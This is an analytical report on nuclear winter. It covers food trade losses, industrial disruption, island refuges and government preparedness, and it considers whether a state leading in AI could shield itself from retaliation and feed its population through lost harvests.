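*Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) examines how 37 Tg of soot would affect trade in wheat, maize, rice and soybeans, which provide about 60 percent of the world's calories. It assumes that each country's exports would fall from their 2022 level by the same percentage as its harvest in the third year after the war. Under that assumption, most countries would lose between half and all of their imports of these crops.

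| Crop | Loss of imports | Main remaining suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | Up to 100% in the United States, Norway and Mongolia; large tonnages in China, Türkiye, Indonesia and Egypt | Australia, with France and Argentina far behind |
| Maize | Most or all in nearly every northern country | South America |
| Soybeans | Severe, including in Southeast Asia, which buys from the United States | Brazil |
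| Rice | 30–50% in most countries | India |

The losses are large because the United States, Canada and Russia sell much of the world's grain and cool severely. Türkiye, which depends on wheat from Russia and Central Asia, loses about 8 million tonnes. If Australia also stopped exporting, the international wheat trade would effectively end.

The rice result in the main analysis depends on India continuing to export rice, even though the 37 Tg scenario is a war between India and Pakistan. That could be right if the soot came from a war elsewhere, but in the scenario as modelled, rice importers would probably do much worse.

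For other crops too, actual losses would probably be larger, because few governments would cut exports and home consumption by the same percentage. Suppose a country harvests 100 tonnes, eats 75 and exports 25. If its harvest falls by 30 percent, to 70 tonnes, its exports in the model fall to 17.5 tonnes. But 70 tonnes is less than the country used to eat, so its government would be under pressure to export nothing.

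After a 150 Tg war, most countries would import almost none of the four crops. The trade that brings Rivers's total to 109 percent would therefore have to include many goods that countries hardly trade today, such as dried seaweed and sugar made from wood.

### What the war does to industry

*Global Industrial Disruption Following Nuclear War* (Blouin, Jehn and Denkenberger, 2024) estimates how much industrial production would survive. It combines a map of industrial sites with the area each warhead would destroy. It then uses seven past disruptions to estimate how much output falls when a given share of sites is lost.

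If Russia hit the United States with 2,030 warheads of 100 to 800 kilotons, American industrial output would fall by about 58 percent. If Russia suffered similar damage, global output would fall by at least 20 percent. If India and Pakistan each fired 85 Hiroshima-size warheads at the other's cities, output would fall by about 5 percent in India and 22 percent in Pakistan. These estimates are based on only seven cases, but the difference between the two wars is large.

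In an earlier version, Blouin and colleagues estimated that the US–Russia war would destroy only 3 percent of the world's industrial infrastructure but cut global output by 25 percent. Most of the lost production would therefore be at factories that survived but lost their suppliers or customers. Electromagnetic pulse attacks, which damage electrical equipment over a wide area, would increase the loss.

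Production of resilient foods could suffer more than industry as a whole, because one missing part can stop an entire plant. A protein factory, for example, could make nothing without a compressor for its fermenters. Electricity might be a smaller problem in a country with gas, since even a badly damaged American grid might supply the 6 percent of normal consumption that the plants need, provided the lines to them still worked. In *No Place to Hide?*, a review of regional resilience to global catastrophes, Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026) warn that wind and solar power would both decline. They also cite a finding that frost could damage most drinking-water systems north of 25°N, an area that includes nearly all of the United States and most of China.

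Farms also depend on industry. If the world stopped making fuel, fertiliser and pesticides and stocks ran out, a typical country's wheat yield would fall about as much as it would with 37 Tg of soot. If the soot and the loss of industry came together, many countries would lose 70 to 100 percent of their food imports, according to the trade study by Jehn and colleagues. The crop-relocation estimate in Rivers's model assumes 100 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare, which would be hard to supply if protein factories needed the same ammonia.

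### Islands with food to spare

A few countries might have a food surplus without any new factories. Boyd and Wilson examined 38 island nations and found five that could still produce at least 2,200 kilocalories per person per day after a 150 Tg war. The table gives figures from their 2022 preprint. Peer review changed some of the numbers but not the main conclusions.

| Country | Normal production (kcal per person per day) | After 150 Tg | Additional people it could feed |
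|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 12,938 | 9,483 | 85 million |
| New Zealand | 9,569 | 4,000 | 4.2 million |
| Iceland | 11,660 | 3,486 | 214,000 |
| Vanuatu | 3,280 | 3,146 | 132,000 |
| Solomon Islands | 3,385 | 2,939 | 231,000 |

Together, the five could feed about 90 million people beyond their own populations, a little over 1 percent of the world. That would help a few trading partners but hardly change the global total.

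New Zealand's surplus also depends on imported fuel. Boyd, Ragnarsson and colleagues found in *Mitigating imported fuel dependency in agricultural production* that the country's stored diesel would last only weeks at the normal rate of use and months under strict rationing. In the Otago Daily Times article *Growing for our own needs*, Boyd puts the limit at about 160 days.

Changing what farmers grow could make the fuel last longer. In a normal climate, growing enough wheat to feed New Zealand would take as little as 5.4 million litres of diesel a year, compared with 12.3 million for potatoes and 38.7 million for dairy. But most of the country's surplus is dairy, and the cold would harm wheat. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* cites a delay of about 40 days in ripening in Canterbury if temperatures fell by 3°C, while grain farther south might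 not ripen at all. Farmers could make biodiesel from crops, but they would need the land, seed and processing plants before the imported fuel ran out.

New Zealand makes few of the parts that keep its tractors, power stations and dairies running, and Boyd and Wilson warn that losing trade for long enough could push the country back to eighteenth-century farming. Australia has more industry and produces over three times as much energy as it uses, though much of it is coal and gas, which most tractors can't burn. *No Place to Hide?* finds Australia resilient to more kinds of catastrophe than any other country, but concludes that even Australia would need trade and international cooperation. Australia's alliance with the United States could also make it a target.

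### Getting food to those who need it

Countries have repeatedly banned food exports after shocks much smaller than a nuclear war, including the rise in rice prices in 2007–08, the start of the Covid pandemic in 2020 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Trade agreements did not prevent these bans, although their number had grown from about 50 in the 1950s to nearly 400 by the 2020s, according to NTI (2025), a group that works to reduce nuclear risks. World Trade Organization rules allow temporary export bans to relieve critical food shortages. Rivers and colleagues think that bans by a few large exporters could lead most other countries to impose their own.

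Food could also fail to reach people within a country. Households and traders who expect a shortage buy early, which raises prices for the poor. Some of the hoarded food might still last into the coldest years. Hungry people may riot or migrate, and a government with too little food may try to seize its neighbour's. Boyd and Wilson include military strength among the 13 factors that make an island a good refuge.

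Importers would also need a way to pay. *Quantitative, Data-driven Network Model for Global Cascading Financial Failure* (2025) estimates how economic losses from an India–Pakistan war would spread. India initially loses 2.7 percent of its economic capacity to deaths and industrial damage, and Pakistan loses 11.6 percent. The median global loss is $812 billion, less than 1 percent of a year's world output. If other countries could redirect all their trade with the two to new partners, the losses would stay within India and Pakistan. These losses are small enough to suggest that international payments would survive a regional war, at least before harvests failed. A war that destroyed American banks, ports and data centres would strain the payment system much more.

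Planning can do a lot to improve food distribution within a country. During the Second World War, British farmers switched from livestock to staple crops, and the government introduced rationing and price controls. The poorest people ate better than they had before the war. But Britain could still import food, and its fields had normal sunlight.

Agreements between countries would be harder to maintain, because nobody could force a hungry exporter to ship its grain. They would still be worth making before a war. In Wild's *Where on Earth is safest from global catastrophe?*, a researcher says the chance of a good compromise afterwards "seems slim". Agreements would be most likely to last if each side needed something from the other. For instance, Australia could trade wheat for diesel and machine parts, and tropical countries could trade potatoes for seed and fertiliser. Resilient foods would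 also help keep trade going, because a government that can feed its own people has less reason to ban exports.

A government should not base its plans on the 109 percent figure, because the objection about distribution is too strong. The results without trade are a safer starting point, although they also assume undamaged industry and orderly rationing. A rich country with intact factories could do better than the 68 percent average, while a poor country that imports food might do much worse.

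### What governments have prepared

As of late 2026, no government appears to have a tested plan for feeding its population through several years of weak sunlight. That includes New Zealand, which researchers often recommend as a refuge. Its government has commissioned work on the country's dependence on imported fuel, including Envisory/Castalia's *Fuel Security Study*. But Boyd and Wilson (2025) criticise the government's draft briefing on long-term hazards for concentrating on familiar local disasters and omitting global catastrophes such as nuclear war. In 2023, Boyd said he and his colleagues knew of no national plan for such an event, not even one that set priorities for rationing.

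Elsewhere, official bodies have mostly studied the danger. The US government funded the National Academies review, which has a chapter on the consequences for society, and the UN panel is still at work. Governments hold grain reserves, but they built them up for bad harvests and price rises.

Researchers have proposed several inexpensive preparations. According to PreventionWeb, the maize researchers at Penn State suggest "agricultural resilience kits", which are stocks of seed suited to colder and shorter seasons in each region. They warn that a shortage of such seed could hold back adaptation. Jehn and colleagues recommend national risk assessments and advance international agreements. Rivers and colleagues estimate that the research and pilot plants needed for a reasonably successful expansion of resilient foods would cost $30 million to $300 million. Even $300 million is less than the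 price of one large plant for making protein from natural gas.

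## How many warheads would have to get through an AI leader's defences

The amount of food a country would have to produce without normal harvests depends on how many cities burn. Several analysts think a large lead in AI could let a state protect its own cities from retaliation. They judge a defence by the damage it prevents on the leader's territory and leave out the smoke from fires elsewhere.

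### The case that a defence could work

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that nuclear powers have been safe from a disarming attack mainly because it would cost too much. The attacker would have to find and destroy almost every weapon before its rival could launch, then stop the missiles it had missed. Pimpale, who works on AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. A state far enough ahead in AI could then afford sensors and interceptors on a scale that has always been too expensive.

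The argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other side spends. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the defender spends ten dollars for every dollar its rival spends and eventually gives up. If AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the missile still costs $1 million, the defender gains the advantage.

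That example assumes a hundredfold fall in price. A tenfold fall would only make the two weapons equally expensive. The two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale cites spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development and 21 to 22 percent on administration and sales. If AI did all of that work for free, 31 to 51 percent of the cost would remain, so the total would fall by a factor of two or three. Pimpale argues that parts would get cheaper too, because much of their price pays for design and testing, and that military products carry extra costs for security and paperwork. A tenfold saving is therefore possible, but only if AI also greatly reduces costs at suppliers and in manufacturing.

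Pimpale's longer assessment, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, is more cautious about interceptors. It finds that a defence built over three to five years could plausibly stop a few dozen warheads that had survived a first strike, but probably could not stop an intact arsenal.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, consider a larger lead, in which one state alone has superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. They suggest that this state might gain a "strategic monopoly" that overturns the nuclear balance. One possible route is a missile defence that removes a rival's ability to strike back. They contrast this with "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can overpower its rivals by other means but still has to fear their nuclear weapons. They expect rivals to sabotage a threatening AI project before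 it gets that far. They also note that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972, because good defences could tempt a state to strike first.

The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* is more sceptical. Even by the US government's optimistic estimate, Golden Dome, its planned missile shield, would take three years to build, and a rival could use that time to build more warheads or sabotage the project. A rival could also deliver weapons without missiles. The essay concludes that the United States probably could not overcome China's deterrent, because China has its own AI industry. It rates the chances higher against Russia, and higher still against the smaller nuclear powers. It agrees with Pimpale that interceptors would need to stop only what a first strike had missed.

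### What a leakage rate hides

Leakage, the share of launched warheads that gets through, depends on how many shots the defence can take at each one. According to Pimpale, the present American system has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of destroying its target. If shots succeed or fail independently, 45 percent of warheads survive one shot, 20 percent survive two, 9 percent survive three and 4 percent survive four. Holding leakage below 5 percent would therefore take four interceptors per warhead, or 4,000 against 1,000 warheads. At that ratio, the existing 44 would be enough for 11 warheads.

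Shots are unlikely to be fully independent, since a decoy that fools one interceptor may fool the next three. The extra shots also worsen the cost-exchange ratio. Four interceptors at $100,000 each cost $400,000 per warhead. Stopping a missile that carries ten warheads would cost $4 million, four times the missile's assumed price, unless the defence hits it before the warheads separate or fits many kill vehicles on each interceptor, as Pimpale proposes.

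Leakage also rises once the defence runs out of interceptors. Suppose it stops 98 percent of the first 800 warheads and none after that. If the attacker sends 800 warheads, 16 get through, which is 2 percent. If it sends 1,000, the last 200 also get through, and leakage rises to about 22 percent. A leakage percentage therefore applies only to an attack of a given size.

### From leaked warheads to soot

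Neither Pimpale's article nor the sceptical essay converts leaked warheads into soot. The calculation below is original and deliberately simple:

soot = warheads launched × leakage × soot per warhead

Suppose a rival launches 1,000 warheads at the leader's cities and 5 percent get through, so 50 arrive. The table estimates the soot they would produce, using three rates from the dispute over city fires. It also gives the percentage of warheads that would have to get through for the soot to reach 5 Tg, the level above which the 2022 famine study finds mass food shortages in most countries.

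| Source of the rate | Soot per warhead | Soot from 50 arrivals | Arrivals for 5 Tg | Leakage for 5 Tg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan war, 37 Tg from 250 warheads | 0.15 Tg | 7.4 Tg | 34 | 3.4% |
| US–Russia war, 150 Tg from 4,400 warheads | 0.034 Tg | 1.7 Tg | 147 | 15% |
| Los Alamos, 0.2 Tg from 100 warheads | 0.002 Tg | 0.1 Tg | about 2,550 | cannot reach it |

At the Los Alamos rate, even 1,000 warheads getting through would produce only 2 Tg, but that rate is for 15-kiloton bombs. The other two rates are for 100-kiloton warheads, which burn a much larger area. If soot grows in proportion to yield, the Los Alamos figure becomes 0.013 Tg per warhead. Fifty warheads would then produce about 0.65 Tg, and 38 percent would have to get through to reach 5 Tg. Correcting for the simulation's short duration would raise the estimate, while correcting for its exaggerated soot factor would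 lower it.

The result depends on how many warheads arrive, so the critical leakage is lower for larger attacks. At the highest rate, it would be 1.9 percent if Russia launched all of its roughly 1,800 deployed warheads, and 5.5 percent if China launched its entire stockpile of 620. A rival hit by a successful first strike might have only 60 warheads left to launch, and more than half of them would have to get through.

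Five teragrams is not the point at which every leader goes hungry. China and the United States run short of food at higher amounts, and the next table gives the leakage at which the same attack with 1,000 warheads would reach them if countries stopped trading food:

| Threshold | At 0.15 Tg per warhead | At 0.034 Tg per warhead |
|---|---|---|
| China runs short (7 Tg) | 4.7% | 21% |
| United States runs short, all feed grain to animals (14 Tg) | 9.5% | 41% |
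| United States runs short, people eat half of the feed grain (30 Tg) | 20% | 88% |

At 20 percent leakage, 200 warheads would strike American cities, and the explosions would be a more urgent problem than the soot. The same is true at lower leakage. The estimates of immediate deaths behind the two higher soot rates average about 500,000 per warhead in the India–Pakistan war and 80,000 in the US–Russia war. At those averages, the warheads needed to produce 5 Tg of soot would directly kill 12 to 17 million people. Any leader who wanted to keep damage low would already count that as a failure, so the climate effects of warheads hitting the leader's own cities would be an added constraint mainly for a government prepared to lose more than ten million people in the explosions.

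### Why the same warhead makes more soot in one place than another

The two higher rates come from the same group of scientists and assume the same yield. They differ by a factor of four because many of the 4,400 warheads in the larger war land outside the crowded districts that hold the most fuel.

A small number of warheads would have effects similar to the South Asian case if the rival aimed at the densest districts and the leader's cities were crowded. Toon and colleagues estimated that 144 warheads on Chinese cities would produce 23 Tg of soot. Their calculation starts with the most populous targets, so the first 50 warheads would produce at least a proportional share, or 8 Tg.

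American cities are less dense. The same group's average for 1,000 warheads on the United States implies that 50 would produce 1.4 Tg of soot. The group had earlier estimated 1.2 Tg from 50 bombs of 15 kilotons on the country's densest targets. A 100-kiloton warhead burns 6.7 times as much ground, which would raise that estimate to 8 Tg if the surrounding ground were equally built up. Because it is less built up, the total is somewhere between 1.4 and 8 Tg, and China would again be the more exposed of the two likely leaders.

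A rival that expected to lose most of its warheads to the defences might aim several at each target, so some that got through would hit places already burning. If it aimed 20 warheads at each of 50 targets and each warhead had a 5 percent chance of getting through, a given target would have a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of being hit at least once. On average, 50 warheads would get through and start 32 separate fires.

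Better data on what cities contain would narrow these ranges. In *COMBUST*, Uhl, Cook and colleagues (2025), including Robock and Toon, mapped the burnable material in the built-up areas of the contiguous United States in squares 250 metres wide. The map separates wood, paper, cloth, plastics and bitumen, and includes vehicles, refineries and almost 100,000 petrol stations. With it, modellers could estimate the soot from each American target instead of assuming 11 tonnes of fuel per person. They would need similar maps of Chinese and Russian cities to estimate the soot from a leader's own attack.

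### Fires outside the shield

Strategists usually judge damage limitation by how much harm it prevents at home. Glaser and Fetter (2016), writing about the United States and China, describe it as the ability to meaningfully reduce the damage that China could inflict on "the U.S. homeland". This is a sensible measure for blast damage, but it leaves out fires abroad. A fire in Tokyo or Berlin would put soot into the same stratosphere as a fire in Chicago.

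The scenario behind the 150 Tg figure shows how large the omission can be. A perfect shield over American territory would stop only 1,000 of the 4,400 warheads and remove 28 Tg of soot from a total that the scientists first put at 180 Tg, leaving about 152 Tg. Dimming levels off at such high amounts, so the shield would reduce the peak cooling of nearly ten degrees by perhaps half a degree, and American fields would still freeze even though the cities were intact.

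Smaller wars show the same effect. If a defence covers only some of the targets, the effective leakage is

(share aimed at defended targets × leakage) + share aimed at undefended targets

Suppose the rival aims 900 of its 1,000 warheads at the leader and 100 at undefended cities in allied or neutral countries. If 5 percent of the 900 leak through, 45 hit the leader and all 100 hit the undefended cities. The overall leakage is then 14.5 percent, almost exactly what it takes to reach 5 Tg of soot at the middle soot rate. Even a perfect defence of the leader's own territory would lower it only to 10 percent. Allies may also be within range of weapons that could never reach the leader.

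Whether the shield protects other countries depends on where it stops a missile. Defences that engage a warhead in the last seconds of its flight cover only a small area, while interceptors that hit a missile soon after launch protect every possible target. Pimpale's proposed defence includes about 100,000 interceptors in orbit for this purpose, at a cost of about $20 billion. They would come closest to protecting the global climate, but they are also the easiest part of the defence to overwhelm, because only those near the launch site can respond. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that reliably destroying one North Korean missile would take more than 1,600 orbiting interceptors, and a faster modern missile many times that. At that rate, 100,000 interceptors could handle at most about 60 of the slower missiles fired together.

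### Self-assured destruction

Interceptors have no effect on the fires that the leader's own warheads start. Robock and Toon (2012), in *Self-assured destruction*, argue that an attack by either the United States or Russia could be suicidal, because the war could cause a nuclear winter even after the cuts planned under New START. Mutual assured destruction depends on a rival's ability to shoot back, but enough smoke from the fires an attacker starts would ruin the attacker's own harvests even if the rival never fired. Robock and Toon complain that military planners treat these effects as collateral damage, and that treaties are based only on how many weapons each side needs to destroy the other's forces.

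*Preliminary Automated Determination of Edibility of Alternative Foods*, a 2019 paper on screening leaves for toxins, describes a similar idea, the "pragmatic limit" on an arsenal. A state passes this limit when the physical consequences of using its weapons would work against its own interests. The paper cites research finding that even a fairly small, one-sided attack on population centres could starve millions.

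Toon's rates give a rough limit. If 144 warheads on Chinese cities produce 23 Tg of soot, the United States would cross its own food thresholds of 14 and 30 Tg after about 90 and 190 warheads. Russian cities hold less fuel, so reaching the same thresholds there would take at least 200 and 430 warheads. A Chinese leader attacking American cities would reach China's threshold of 7 Tg with no more than 250 warheads, well within its present stockpile. All of these numbers are far below what the United States could use, so the argument is strong against any plan to burn cities if Toon's rates are about right, but it fails at the Los Alamos rate.

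### Strikes that burn few cities

A leader trying to disarm its rival would have little reason to burn cities. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press estimate in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017) that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened missile silo in 1985 and has about a 90 percent chance today. Greater accuracy lets an attacker use a less powerful nuclear warhead, or in some cases a conventional one. In *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016), they argue that accurate nuclear strikes could cause almost no fallout and far fewer deaths.

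They are concerned with fallout and casualties, but smaller warheads on remote targets would also start fewer and smaller fires. Under Toon's assumption that burned area grows in proportion to yield, a warhead of 0.3 kilotons, about the weakest in the American arsenal, burns roughly a quarter of a square kilometre. A thousand of them would produce only about 0.7 Tg of soot, even if they all fell on districts with 16 grams of fuel per square centimetre, the high value assumed for Hiroshima. A thousand 5-kiloton warheads on the same districts would produce about 11 Tg. The choice of target therefore has little effect on the climate at the smallest yields but a large one at a few kilotons.

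Missile silos are mostly far from cities, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that the superpowers put them there on purpose. Other military targets are less isolated. Pimpale cites a 1986 simulation of an attack on the United States in which the immediate effects of strikes on missile silos killed 100,000 to 200,000 people, while those of strikes on bomber bases killed 4.2 to 6.7 million. These death tolls allow a crude estimate of how much fuel would burn. At 11 tonnes of fuel per person, with 2 percent of it becoming soot and four-fifths of that soot reaching the stratosphere, the silo strikes would produce at most 0.04 Tg and the bomber-base strikes 0.7 to 1.2 Tg. These estimates are low because they leave out the fuel for people in the burned areas who would survive the immediate effects.

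An attack that included refineries, ports and other war-supporting industry would produce much more smoke, as in the 1980s calculation of a Soviet attack, which gave 21 Tg. Even in the National Academies' US–China war scenario, which concentrates on military targets, 180 of the 400 warheads explode in or next to cities.

Hidden weapons also complicate the low-yield reply. Lieber and Press defend keeping nuclear weapons for these strikes partly because a larger explosion leaves more room for error when a mobile target has moved. An attacker unsure of a target's position would have reason to use larger warheads, which would burn more ground, though many of those targets would be in the countryside. Lieber and Press also accept that many countries could make their forces much harder to destroy, given enough time and motivation. A rival could station more of its weapons near cities, which would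 endanger its own people but make a low-smoke attack harder.

The reply therefore works for an attack that uses very small warheads against silos. Such an attack would need a new arsenal, since the most numerous type of warhead on American submarines today yields 90 kilotons. The reply is much weaker for an attack that uses existing warheads against ports, command posts and bases. A successful low-smoke attack would also leave the rival few warheads that could get through the leader's defences, but if the attack failed, the rival could launch hundreds. Averaging these outcomes would be misleading, and whether a leader would accept the gamble is a separate question.

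### Where the climate limit still applies

The next table combines retaliation with the leader's own attack. The cases are illustrative. Each fire in a city counts as one 100-kiloton warhead, except in the Los Alamos column, which uses the lower rate for 15-kiloton bombs.

| Case | Urban fires | Soot at 0.15 Tg each | Soot at 0.034 Tg each | Soot at 0.002 Tg each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader burns no cities; rival launches 60 warheads and 5% leak | 3 | 0.4 Tg | 0.1 Tg | under 0.01 Tg |
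| Rival launches 1,000 and 5% leak | 50 | 7.4 Tg | 1.7 Tg | 0.1 Tg |
| Leader hits 100 urban targets; rival launches 60 and 5% leak | 103 | 15 Tg | 3.5 Tg | 0.2 Tg |
| Rival launches 1,000, including 100 at undefended cities; 5% of the rest leak | 145 | 21 Tg | 4.9 Tg | 0.3 Tg |
| Rival launches 1,000 and the defence runs out after 800 | 216 | 32 Tg | 7.4 Tg | 0.4 Tg |

If Los Alamos is right, soot would not restrain the leader in any of these cases. At the highest rate, China would have enough food only in the first case. The United States could still feed itself in every case but the last, though in the third and fourth its people would have to eat grain that now goes to animals.

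The evidence on city fires suggests a rate between the two higher ones. If targets contain half the assumed fuel and a third of them don't produce firestorms, the highest rate falls to about 0.05 Tg of soot per warhead. It would then take about 100 burning urban targets to reach 5 Tg, about 140 for China to run short of food, and between 280 and 600 for the United States to do so. Those targets could be in any country, and the leader's own warheads could have set them on fire.

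## Whether a leader that can feed itself would be free to act

An AI leader could try to escape the climate limit by making food that does not depend on a normal harvest. The United States has enough energy to do this, but it would have to build factories far faster than any country does now. Even a leader that kept its own people well fed would face a world with much less trade, weaker allies and perhaps billions of dead. Some governments might accept those consequences, and a government that doubted the science might not expect them.

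### The energy for a national diet

The calculation below is original. It uses a demanding case, in which bacteria fed on hydrogen supply all of the country's food and the hydrogen comes from splitting water with electricity.

1. If 340 million people eat 2,100 kilocalories a day, they take in 714 billion kilocalories, or 830 gigawatt-hours. Spread over 24 hours, that is 35 gigawatts of food energy.
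2. About 16.5 percent of the energy that goes into such a plant ends up as food, so the plants need 210 gigawatts.
3. Burning fuel for heat can supply a little over a quarter of this. The other 150 gigawatts have to be electricity.
4. Allowing for 12 percent waste raises the electricity to about 175 gigawatts.
5. American power stations generate about 500 gigawatts on average, so food would take 35 percent of the country's electricity.

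A country that shut down part of its ordinary industry could probably spare that much electricity. But smoke would cut its solar power, and the leader's data centres would compete for the remaining supply. Making most of the food from natural gas would avoid much of this demand.

A partial harvest would also reduce the load. The table applies the same calculation to the American shortfalls in Xia's famine study, assuming that countries stop trading food and people eat half the feed grain.

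| Soot | People the harvest can't feed | Electricity needed | Share of average generation | Protein plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 Tg | 34% | 60 GW | 12% | 190 |
| 47 Tg | 65% | 115 GW | 23% | 360 |
| 150 Tg | 98% | 170 GW | 34% | 550 |

China would need about 725 gigawatts of electricity for a full diet, more than half of what its power stations generate. Making the hydrogen from coal instead would take 90 gigawatts of electricity and about 630 million tonnes of coal a year, less than a tenth of world production, based on the figures in *Potential of microbial protein from hydrogen for preventing mass starvation* (García Martínez, Egbejimba and colleagues, 2021). The 2,300 plants would cost between $2 trillion and $2.9 trillion if crews built them around the clock.

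### What AI would have to speed up

For both countries, building the plants is therefore harder than supplying the energy. Supplying the full American diet would take about 560 plants, with electrolysers equal to about 18,000 units the size of the one at Shell's Rheinland refinery. The bacteria would also need about 16 percent of the world's current output of the magnesium salt that García Martínez's team identified as a possible bottleneck.

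Fasihi, Jouzi and colleagues (2025) give newer figures in *Global potential of sustainable single-cell protein based on variable renewable electricity*. Some of these researchers work for Solar Foods, a Finnish company with a demonstration plant. They expect the first small commercial plant in 2028 and the first full-scale one in 2030, and their capital cost estimates are two to five times those in most earlier studies. Each full-scale plant would have 120 fermentation tanks of 200 cubic metres. Feeding the United States would take about 41,000 of these tanks. Under their roadmap, the whole world would make about 48 million tonnes of protein powder a year by 2050, which is less than the 56 million tonnes Americans would need if they ate nothing else.

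AI that only designed plants would not help enough. It might save most of the year engineers usually spend on planning, but someone would still have to roll the steel, weld the tanks and connect the power lines. On the assumptions behind the natural gas schedule, robots that worked day and night without slowing down would finish a plant in 21 weeks, compared with 27 for human shifts around the clock. To do much better, robots would have to work faster than people or there would have to be far more of them, and the factories that supply them with parts would have to speed up too.

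García Martínez's team estimated how much food the world could get from hydrogen protein if its chemical, power, paper and brewing industries spent their whole investment budget on building the plants. By the end of the first year, the plants would supply 1 to 2 percent of the world's calories, which is only a quarter to a half of what Americans need. If the United States controlled a quarter of this construction capacity, it could make 6 to 11 percent of its own food. Supplying all its food within a year would take roughly 9 to 17 times as much construction capacity.

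A speed-up of that size is not absurd for this kind of leader. If AI brings the tenfold fall in military costs that Pimpale expects, factories that make cheap interceptors could presumably also make cheap tanks and compressors for food plants. A leader would also need several years to build a missile shield, and it could build the food plants at the same time. The plants would not have to replace the whole diet. About 130 would cover the country's minimum protein needs, and García Martínez's team recommends stopping there because other foods supply calories faster.

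Grain stocks determine how long a country can wait for the plants. Feeding the whole country for a year would take about 2.9 billion bushels of maize, a little over half of what the ethanol industry used in 2022. A stock of 1.5 billion bushels, a fairly typical level just before the autumn harvest, would last six months. If the harvest still met two-thirds of the country's needs, the same stock would last a year and a half. Farms and elevators hold several times as much after the harvest, so a leader that chose when to fight could fight then.

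The plants, and the grid that powers them, would also have to survive the war. García Martínez's team assumes a catastrophe that leaves global industry largely intact. A few hundred large factories would be obvious targets for a rival with a few dozen warheads left, and robots would be of little use if the strike cut them off from their data centres. Even a perfect missile shield might not prevent such a strike. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out that a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into an enemy's territory or send them into its ports on underwater drones. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, for such attacks.

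A leader that prepared for years and kept most of the retaliation off its territory could probably feed its people. One that started building after the war would depend mainly on stored grain and whatever its fields still produced.

### What the leader would still lose

According to the 2025 National Academies review, supply chains span the continents far more than they did when scientists first described nuclear winter. An AI leader depends on them more than most countries do. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines from the Netherlands, and it imports most of its food. A famine in East Asia could stop the supply of chips even if no warhead landed near a chip factory. A leader could avoid this only by first building the whole supply chain at home, including the mines and the production of specialised chemicals.

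Allies would suffer for the same reason. Those that import much of their food, such as Japan, could go hungry even after a small war if trade stopped. The leader could share its own food, but it would need more plants to produce it and would have to decide which allies to save. Governments that lost a third of their people because of the leader's war might stop hosting its bases or following its lead.

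If the estimates for the largest wars are right, famine could kill billions of people beyond the leader's allies, most of them in countries that took no part in the war. Scouras and colleagues say in their 2024 report that nuclear powers have a legal duty to avoid collateral damage grossly out of proportion to their military aim. They find it hard to imagine an aim that could justify billions of such deaths.

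### Whether a government would accept these losses

One view is that losses like these would restrain any government, however safe its own people were. The best historical evidence is from the late 1940s, when the United States had nuclear weapons for several years before the Soviet Union did and did not use them to disarm its rival. According to Winter-Levy, American leaders held back because they doubted that the public would tolerate a surprise attack and did not want another war or to be the aggressor. A leader that starved a billion foreigners would face the same objections on a much larger scale, and survivors in every country would have reason to resist its rule.

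The 1940s are an imperfect guide, though. The United States had few bombs at first and would have faced a long war in Europe even if it had used them all. It was also far enough ahead to wait. A government that expected to lose its lead within months might see waiting as more dangerous than acting.

The opposite view is that a ruthless or desperate government would accept the losses. Dictators have let millions of their own citizens starve, so the deaths of strangers abroad might not stop them. Others would also share the blame for a famine. People would die over several years, partly because other governments had banned exports or hoarded grain, and the leader could say that its rival had started the fires. Nuclear planning in democracies also gives this view some support. In their 2023 essay, Scouras and colleagues write that some officials and experts think nuclear war is already so terrible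 that billions of extra deaths would hardly affect deterrence. They call this illogical, but add that it becomes true if military planners believe it.

Both views are probably right about some governments. An AI leader is less likely to be desperate than its rival, which fears being overtaken. A leader is therefore rather unlikely to knowingly starve much of the world to win a race it is already winning. A more plausible danger is a leader that fears attack or doesn't believe the famine will happen.

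### Four decades of official caution

The US government has held the second position, or something close to it, for most of the time since 1983. Congress required the Pentagon to assess what nuclear winter meant for its policies on weapons, arms control and civil defence. Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger (1985) replied with a 17-page report, *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate*.

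More than half of the report is about the science. Weinberger accepted that the basic mechanism was broadly right but stressed that nobody could predict the size of the effect. He cited a Defense Science Board task force, which thought the evidence allowed for either months of freezing or no lasting effect. He also cited a Pentagon-funded study of wildfires that found 30 to almost 300 times less smoke than the TTAPS team had assumed for comparable fires. These were reasonable points at the time, and some of the uncertainty about fires remains.

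The policy part proposed no changes. Weinberger said that the possibility of climatic effects only strengthened the need to prevent nuclear war, and that the existing means of preventing it were sound. He wrote that American strategy did not target populations, and that more accurate weapons had already helped to cut the stockpile's total yield to nearly a quarter of its earlier level. He rejected the idea that fear of nuclear winter would itself deter Soviet leaders, because the United States could not know what they believed. Civil defence would stay the same until the science improved.

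Weinberger's main new answer was the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a missile shield. He argued that even a single layer of defence might reduce the atmospheric effects of a war more than any arms cuts Moscow was likely to accept soon. An AI leader could make the same argument today, but the argument would still leave out the fires the leader's own warheads start abroad.

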